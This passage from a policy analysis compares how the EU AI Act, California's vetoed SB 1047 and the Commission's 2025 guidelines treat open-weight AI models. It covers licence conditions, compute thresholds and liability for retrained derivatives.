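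Open developers are also not necessarily transparent, because somebody who downloads a model's weights learns little about the data used to train it. Some advocates of openness objected to the December deal for this reason, and because they feared open-washing.

Companies that build products on a model also need its documentation. If the developer of an open model does not have to provide it, a small firm using it must work out the model's limits itself or choose a closed model. The exemption depends on the licence, so a company worth billions gets the same relief as a doctoral student.

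Defenders of open models can partly answer this. A student who had to write regulatory documentation might not publish, and outsiders can test an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow. That is a good reason to spare students and small laboratories, but it does little to justify sparing a large company, which already has most of the documentation. Basing relief on the developer's size would have fitted the argument better. The Act allows small firms simplified ways to comply and spares people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, but it offers the open-source exemption to developers of any size.

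For the most capable models, the case against an exemption is clearly stronger, and it largely prevailed.

### What the final law exempts

Four articles favour open release in the agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2024) published before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, unless somebody markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which requires chatbots to identify themselves and developers to mark synthetic content. The Act requires very little of systems outside those categories, so this exemption removes almost no obligations, although it looks the broadest. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited". The exemption also covers only systems. Under Recital 97, a model becomes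 part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, so a developer who publishes only weights must rely on other articles.

Legislators can also narrow this exemption without amending it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 2(12) alone but added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply to providers if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Open systems that fall under Article 5 lose the exemption, so the new bans apply to them too, from 2 December 2026. The legislators allowed for differences in control by explaining in a recital that a provider's response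 to reported misuse need only be reasonable given how it released the system, with open-source release as an example. The US Congress similarly narrowed an exemption for old power plants in 1990 without amending it.

Article 25(4) requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the makers need to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt, unless they are publishing general-purpose models. Recital 89 encourages the exempt developers to publish model cards and data sheets voluntarily. The 2026 amendment restated the clause with the same exemption and made breaches of the duty punishable by fines.

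The other two provisions matter most for open-weight models. For models without systemic risk, Article 53(2) exempts developers of open models from two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
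| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative (non-EU developers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk criteria | No | No | Yes |
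| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is therefore modest, and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". It is modest partly because the ordinary duties are modest. The Spanish draft of November 2023 would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, but the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The Act's exemption mainly spares open developers paperwork, whereas an exemption from the November duties would have spared them a safety test.

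To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under Recital 102, the licence may require users to credit the original developer and to share their own versions on comparable terms. The Commission has since read these conditions strictly, and Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a ban on commercial use disqualifies a licence.

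In Recital 103, the legislators excluded from the exemption any component whose provider charges for it or for related technical support, or collects users' personal data for purposes other than the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exclusion does not apply to transactions between very small firms, and posting a component in an open repository does not by itself trigger it. Many open-source companies earn their income from support contracts, so the recital could exclude a large part of the industry. But Article 53(2) contains no such condition, so, as with Parliament's draft, developers have to work out how far a recital can narrow an article.

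Recitals 102 and 104 give the reasoning for the exemption. A model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public counts as highly transparent, so its developer need not write separate documentation. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory because none of this public information reveals the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The gap in this argument is testing. Closed developers must document how they tested the model and what they found, but an open developer below the systemic-risk level need not publish its test results or give them to a regulator. Anyone can repeat the tests once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to reconsider the release.

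### The 10^25 presumption

A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would find that hard to judge before release, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). Under Recital 111, the count includes initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

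A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a language model as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it needs about 1.08 × 10^25 and falls above it. At the 10^26 in the Spanish draft, the same text would have allowed about 1.1 trillion parameters.

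Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important for models the developer plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to enforce after release. The main strength of the compute test for open models is that regulators can apply it while the developer still has the only copy.

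The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the systemic-risk duties apply. The Commission can also change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

Training compute measures the resources used to train a model, and is only an indirect measure of its capability. As training methods improve, new models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations can do more each year while staying below the threshold. The legislators foresaw this and wrote in Recital 111 that the threshold should change with algorithmic progress. Without such changes, the exemption is vulnerable to the "policy decay" that Waikar describes.

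The definition of high-impact capabilities has a less obvious weakness, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day. Suppose an open model trained below the threshold can help someone build a weapon, and closed models could do the same six months earlier but have since improved. The open model does not match the most advanced models, although it is as dangerous as they were then. The Commission might still be able to designate it because of its impact, for example if very many people use it. But a category meant to catch dangerous models would work better if it were defined by fixed levels of danger.

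### One small model, released three ways

Suppose a company in Lisbon trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training takes about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training counts as general-purpose.

If the company keeps the weights private and sells access, it must prepare technical documentation for regulators and a separate set for customers who build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. If it also offers its own chatbot, it must design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine.

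If the company instead publishes the weights under a permissive licence, together with information on the model's architecture and use, it no longer has to produce either set of documentation. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Because the company is in the EU, it never needed a representative there, so the exemption removes only the documentation requirements. The company might lose the exemption if it sells support for the model. It must also avoid restrictive licence terms, such as a ban on commercial use.

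Now a manufacturer in Munich downloads the open model and builds it into medical software that reads patients' notes and warns doctors of likely blood poisoning. EU law requires an outside safety assessment for such software, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer has to manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight and pass the assessment, even though the model is openly licensed. Publishing the finished software as open source would not remove these duties, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendment, the duties start on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The amendment also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly.

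Once the high-risk rules apply, the Lisbon company may also face a new duty. Article 53(2) frees it from preparing documentation for companies that build on its model, but Article 25(4) requires suppliers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to agree in writing on what the maker of a high-risk system needs from them. The company could argue that it "supplies" nothing to people who download a public file. However, the drafters expressly left general-purpose models out of Article 25(4)'s open-source exemption, which suggests that they wanted the duty to apply. It remains unclear how an open developer would sign agreements with companies it doesn't know, since the Lisbon company may not even know that the Munich manufacturer exists.

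### The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive

Other EU laws from the same period also treat open source favourably. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on FOSS* (2024), on a Commission website, lists four laws dealing with open source that were finalised within a few months of each other. Besides the AI Act, the most important are the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

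The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected toys and operating systems. It entered into force in December 2024, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*. It covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Legislators created a third category between companies and volunteers, "open-source software stewards", for organisations such as foundations that provide long-term support for software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities cannot fine them.

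The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The new version, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI. It does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for its defects.

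The three laws show clear signs of a common template. In June 2023 the FSFE called on legislators to transfer the safeguards for free software from Parliament's version of the AI Act to the other two laws. All three put the main responsibility on the company that turns open-source components into a product. The condition about personal data in Recital 103 of the AI Act also appears almost word for word in the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act. It goes back at least to a 2019 directive on digital content, which excluded free software on similar terms, so EU drafters already had wording about open source before anyone asked them to exempt AI models.

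The template does not extend to large AI models, however. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive protect people who act outside commerce. Article 53(2) of the AI Act, as worded, also protects a large company that publishes a model as part of its business strategy, if it meets the licence and publication conditions. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services might therefore be exempt from documentation under the AI Act and still face claims under the Product Liability Directive, if a court decides that the release was a commercial activity. But the AI Act's exemption is the only one of the three that ends when the technology becomes too capable.

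This is weak evidence that exemptions spread by themselves, because the same institutions negotiated all three laws at about the same time, under pressure from some of the same organisations. The rules for stewards are a more useful precedent. Legislators found that neither a full exemption nor the full duties of a manufacturer suited open-source foundations, so they wrote a short list of duties that foundations can carry out. They could write a similar list for companies that publish powerful models, but most of those duties would have to apply before release, while the developer still controls the weights.

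## The open-source dispute over California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on 7 February 2024, while the EU institutions were finishing the AI Act. The bill had no exemption for open models, whereas the AI Act exempts most of them from some duties. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties would apply to developers of the most powerful systems, not to startups with less powerful models.

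The first version of SB 1047 defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" but used the term only to set up an advisory committee, and the final version's list of definitions omitted it. A company that published a model large enough to be covered would have had the same duties as one that kept its model private. Much of the dispute was about whether a company could carry out those duties once it had published its model.

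### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. This compute threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) noted that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute in California's threshold. No open-weight model then available would have been covered.

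The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight; and other comparably severe harms.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test what the model might do, including after others modified it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.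 From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

Because most of these duties applied before release, SB 1047 would have filled the gap that a purely control-based duty leaves.

The Attorney General would have enforced the duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 per cent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages, and after a catastrophe the damages could have been far larger than the penalties.

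### How the drafts changed for open developers

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill between 7 February and 3 September. The three below show the main changes for open developers. The middle column gives the text the Assembly's privacy committee proposed in June.

| | February | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
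| When a retrained copy becomes somebody else's responsibility | Never | At 3 × 10^25 operations of retraining | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
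| Formal role for the open-source community | An advisory committee | One of five board seats and an advisory committee | One of nine board seats |

The February 2024 version of SB 1047, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, counted any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as a derivative. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would generally have had to implement reasonable safeguards to stop people from using it "to create a derivative model that was used to cause a critical harm".

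Under the bill as it stood by early June, a copy of a model stopped being a derivative once somebody had retrained it with more than 25 per cent of the original computing power. The Assembly committee replaced this percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and made whoever crossed it responsible for the new model. The two rules are almost the same for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the threshold fell from 25 per cent of the original compute to 3 per cent.

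The committee's staff doubted that the line was in the right place. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI advised customers that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Those tokens amount to one part in 65 million of the original training text, but the bill held the original developer responsible for retraining that used almost a third of the original compute. The staff admitted in their analysis that it was "not clear that this is possible". The committee responded by letting a new state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027.

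Open developers then had to worry that the agency would lower the compute threshold and turn ordinary users into regulated developers. Wiener's August amendments added a floor of $10 million. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the co-sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spends less than this on fine-tuning has no obligations, and that no agency could change the figure. The bill's main thresholds implied a price of one dollar for 10^18 operations. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the floor would have made no difference at first. It protected people in case the compute threshold was lowered or computing became cheaper.

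The February version of the bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all machines in the possession of "a person", without specifying that this person was the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch" and described it as covering all copies on all computers. A developer who had published the model's weights could not have complied with the requirement under that reading.

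The Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the June text still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final version changed this to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Earlier drafts required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The June text stated only that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care", which Calvin describes as the most common standard in existing liability law. The final bill listed what a court should consider, such as the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of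 similar developers.

In June, the Assembly committee amended the bill to create a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat reserved for "a member of the open-source community" appointed by the governor. The August amendments enlarged the board to nine and added experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, so the open-source share fell from a fifth to a ninth. Members could have no financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the open-source seat could have gone to a volunteer or an academic, but not to someone with shares in a large open-model developer covered by the bill.

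### A published model that a stranger retrains

Suppose a company in San Diego trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million. It teaches the model to refuse questions about weapons and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $2,000 retraining the model on virus research papers, which also removes the refusals. Somebody then uses the retrained model to build a biological weapon that kills many people.

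Under the February version, the company could have avoided most duties by making a "positive safety determination". To make one, it would have had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, even after others modified it. If another developer had already found the same weakness in a comparable model, the determination would have been unreasonable and would not have protected the company.

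Without a valid determination, the company would have needed reasonable safeguards against what the stranger did. It would also have had to impose "reasonable requirements" on people who modified the model. It could have put these in a licence, but could hardly have enforced them against someone it had never met. On the broad reading of the shutdown duty, it would have had to be able to switch off the stranger's copy. The stranger would have had no duties, even if it had been a corporation spending $40 million on the retraining, because the duties fell only on developers of original models. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and an order to delete the weights, but the order would not have affected copies that other people held.

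Under the final version, the stranger would still have had no duties, because $2,000 is far below the $10 million floor. The company would not have had to shut down a copy it did not control. To hold the company liable for the attack, the Attorney General would have had to show that it had violated its duties and that its model had caused or materially enabled the deaths.

The company could argue that the attacker would have managed equally well without its model. It could also argue that the information was available elsewhere, but only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found it. Calvin says this exclusion does not cover, for example, the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers.

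The company's liability would then have depended mainly on what it did before release. If it had retrained its own model on similar papers, measured the results carefully and found no serious risk, it would have had a good defence. If it had found the danger and released the model anyway, it would have violated the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. If it had never tested for the danger, it would have breached its duty to test.

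If a corporation had instead spent $40 million retraining the model with 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties itself. This clearly improved on the February version, which left responsibility with a company that had no say in the retraining.

The final text had a puzzling defect. The August amendments also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a covered model derivative. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The stranger's $2,000 copy would then have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, and the company could have argued that the bill did not make it responsible for that copy. The Attorney General could have replied that the original model had materially enabled the attack and that the company had to test for modifications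 anyway. Calvin describes the floor as relief for people who fine-tune models, so the sponsors probably did not intend to relieve the original developer of responsibility for cheap modifications.

### The two sides

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" in a statement reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The supporters listed in June also included the California council of the service workers' union SEIU and research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it.

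The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, other trade associations, and two of Silicon Valley's most influential investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener accused the two investors of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" in a public letter and compared the fight to "Jets vs Sharks", the gangs in *West Side Story*. In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that Wiener meant well but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The newsletter From the New World went further, claiming that the bill was "going out of its way to target open source" through its rule on derivatives.

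Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, had the most obvious commercial interest in the open-source question. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". OpenAI (2024), which mainly sold access to closed models, also opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, emphasising its support for federal regulation.

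Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) took a more moderate position in a joint letter of 8 August. They praised some parts of the bill, including its plan for a public computing cluster, and asked for "significant changes" to the rest. EleutherAI and Hugging Face had signed the joint paper on open source and the EU AI Act a year earlier. In the California letter, they asked for clearer standards and a broader definition of open source but did not request an exemption for open models.

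Wiener told Lawfare that he had published an outline in September 2023 to invite criticism, that GitHub and the AI company Anthropic had engaged in good faith, and that he had significantly amended the bill in response to the open-source community.

### Which objections the amendments met

The complaint about kill switches was the easiest to resolve. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and then ranking member of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, warned Wiener on 7 August that no entrepreneur would build on a model "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". This would have been a serious problem under the bill's February version, but the complaint was largely out of date by August, and the final wording removed any remaining doubt. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Wiener had said earlier that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession.

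The amendments also addressed most of the concerns of people who modify models. A student or startup that fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million would have had no duties. A developer would not have been responsible for a model that someone else had modified beyond that threshold.

Mozilla and its co-signatories feared that rising compute use would soon bring startups and universities above the main threshold. The $100 million cost condition was a good answer to this concern, but only the Legislature could change the figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that if training with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, a dangerous model could fall outside the bill until legislators amended it.

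However, exempting small companies did not protect their access to models. Lofgren pointed out that small companies had advanced models to use because larger ones had published them. Opponents told Bloomberg Law (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*) that Meta and similar companies might stop publishing models to reduce their liability. A startup with no duties under SB 1047 could then still have lost the model it had built its product on. Wiener's assurance that he was "not looking to cover startups" did not address this problem.

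The central objection, that no developer can answer for what others do with published weights, survived in a narrower form. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This exaggerated even the early drafts, which required only reasonable measures. Mozilla and its co-signatories compared the duty to asking the maker of a word processor to ensure that nobody types a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a kidnapper can write the note by hand, whereas the final bill covered only harms that the model had caused or materially enabled.

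In their other, stronger argument, they doubted that a developer could identify sufficient tests for derivatives when nobody knows what other people will make from the model. The change to "reasonable care" helped, because a developer who had tested seriously could fail to prevent harm without breaking the law. But a court would have judged that care after a disaster, in a field without settled tests. Lofgren complained that the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not yet exist.

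The extra legal risk the bill created is easy to overstate. California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis, so someone harmed by a negligently released model could have tried to sue its developer even without SB 1047. The bill added testing and audit duties that applied before any harm occurred, and gave the Attorney General the power to enforce them.

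Some of the additions would have been harder on open developers, although they were worded the same for all developers. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the bill would not have let a contract waive liability for a violation or shift it to users. Developers would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement for as long as a model remained publicly available. A closed developer could have ended this duty by withdrawing the model, but for an open developer it might never have ended.

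The bill would have affected open and closed models most differently when a model had a dangerous capability. A company that sold access to the model could add filters, monitor customers and argue that the remaining risk was reasonable, but a company that published the weights could not rely on safeguards that a stranger could remove for $2,000. If it discovered before release that cheap retraining would enable the model to help with a biological weapon, the bill would probably have prohibited publication. In September, after the last amendments, MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) still carried a warning that the bill could slow or even stop the release of open models.

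No amendment could have removed this objection without removing much of the bill's purpose. The sponsors wanted developers to hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and that risk is no more acceptable when the developer has given up the means to reduce it. Lofgren accepted that the dangers of open release might justify such a precaution but, citing NTIA's July 2024 report, thought the evidence did not yet support it. Her disagreement with the sponsors was therefore mainly about whether to legislate before that evidence existed. The bill's high threshold strengthens the sponsors' case on this point, because a rule that covered no existing model would have burdened open developers little while the evidence came in.

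### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments, which included concessions to open developers, had weakened the bill. Clear majorities in both chambers still voted for safety duties without an open-source exemption, despite months of warnings that the bill would end open releases.

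Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members of each chamber, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill's final vote met that threshold in the Senate but fell six short in the Assembly. The Legislature did not override the veto, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the bill's last action as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

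Governor Newsom's letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), does not mention open source, published weights or derivative models. Newsom objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objects that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that its approach was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

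These reasons have mixed implications for open developers. A law based on where people use AI, which Mistral had argued for in Europe, would suit them because it would put the main duties on the companies that deploy models. But a law that also covered small, specialised models would be much worse for them than SB 1047, because the $100 million condition that Newsom criticised kept almost all of them out of the bill.

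Wiener had added that condition partly to reassure smaller developers. The February version had no minimum cost and also covered models that performed similarly to one trained with 10^26 operations. It could therefore have covered a cheaper general-purpose model, though perhaps not the specialised ones that worried Newsom. The amendments that made the bill easier for startups to accept also made it more vulnerable to the governor's first objection.

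The campaign for a veto had put much more weight on open source than Newsom's veto message did. The *Open Letter* to Newsom warned that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development". Newsom may have found such arguments persuasive and left them out of his message, but nothing in it shows this. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On the day of the veto, he announced that his administration had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

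CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and claimed that the bill would have stifled innovation. The bill's co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible development in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), but credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action presented the veto as a victory for large technology companies over the public.

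The veto is poor evidence that open-source exemptions are entrenched, because California had no such exemption and Governor Newsom gave other reasons for his decision. Legislators could still have learned from the campaign that imposing duties on open developers is politically risky. Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, SB 53, focused on transparency and left out the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

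## EU guidance and enforcement on open models, 2025 to 2026

SB 1047 failed before anyone had to apply it to an open model, but the EU's exemption was already law, so someone had to decide which developers could claim it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July, appeared two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. They contain about four pages on the exemption's conditions, which the Act states in a single sentence.

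The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the Commission alone enforces these duties and does so based on its own reading, so a developer who disagrees risks a fine and a court case. The Commission can also rewrite the guidelines without the votes in Parliament and Council that amending the Act would require, so it can narrow or widen the exemption within the limits of the Act's wording.

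### Licence terms that end the exemption

The Commission considers a developer outside the exemption if the licence withholds the right to access, use, modify or distribute the model. The table applies the guidelines to some common licence terms. "Probably" and "unclear" mark cases where the Commission gives no matching example.

| Licence term | Does the model keep the exemption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
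| Users must credit the developer and share their versions on the same terms | Yes | The Commission accepts both conditions |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No | The Commission lists this as disqualifying |
| No redistribution | No | The Commission lists this as disqualifying |
| Companies above a certain number of users need a separate licence | No | The Commission lists this as disqualifying |
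| Identity check before download | Yes, if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin | The Commission accepts reasonable security measures |
| No use for building biological weapons | Probably | The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms |
| No military use | Unclear | The ban may be too broad to be proportionate |
| No use by the developer's competitors | Probably not | The ban has no safety purpose and singles out certain users |

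The best-known user cap is in Meta's Llama licences, which require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, but under the guidelines the clause still disqualifies any Llama model that would otherwise be exempt. Charging large users is a separate ground for disqualification, because the Commission counts free use up to a certain scale, with payment above it, as monetisation. A licence that only required large companies to display the model's name might still qualify, because the developer could argue that this was a form of credit.

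Licence terms that ban particular uses are harder to judge. The Commission writes that a licence should allow use without restrictions other than credit and comparable terms, but it also accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on making nerve gas should pass easily. A ban on all military use would be harder to defend as proportionate, because it would also cover an army's payroll software.

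The Commission accepted safety terms and so mostly avoided penalising companies that forbid weapons work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that this is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition rules out restrictions on fields of use.

### Paid services and required information

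The Commission also took a lenient view of Recital 103, under which a developer who sells support could lose the exemption. Under its reading, support counts as monetisation only if users have to buy it or the model would not work without it. A developer can sell optional support, plug-ins and a premium version with advanced features, as long as the free model remains fully usable.

A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if it hosts the model only on a platform that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. The Commission treats requiring personal data like charging money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it.

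The information published with the weights must be clear enough for others to run and modify the model. At a minimum, developers must describe the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product. Closed developers must give their business customers much of the same information, so open developers still do part of the work the Act exempts them from.

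The larger benefit is that exempt developers need not keep the technical file that closed developers keep for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The file covers the training process, the data used for training and testing, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. Exempt developers also need not publish their training code or data, though they must publish a summary of the training content. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

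### Models that need no exemption

Many small developers fall outside the rules for general-purpose models altogether. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had proposed a different figure during the consultation, but changed it because the models in its list of examples trained with less than 10^23 operations came from academic groups and non-profit researchers. A student whose model falls outside the definition has fewer obligations than one who relies on the open-source exemption, which still requires a copyright policy and a training summary.

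People who modify somebody else's model also rarely have duties. The Commission considers them providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, that means training on about 2.7 trillion more. SB 1047, by contrast, set a fixed threshold. The Commission argues that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how retraining above its threshold would change a model's risks. This implies that developers of models with systemic risk should foresee what people can do with fine-tuning that takes little compute.

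The guidelines are more generous about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, but the case for this generosity is less convincing. The developer need not count the operations used to train the larger model when calculating whether the smaller one exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations.

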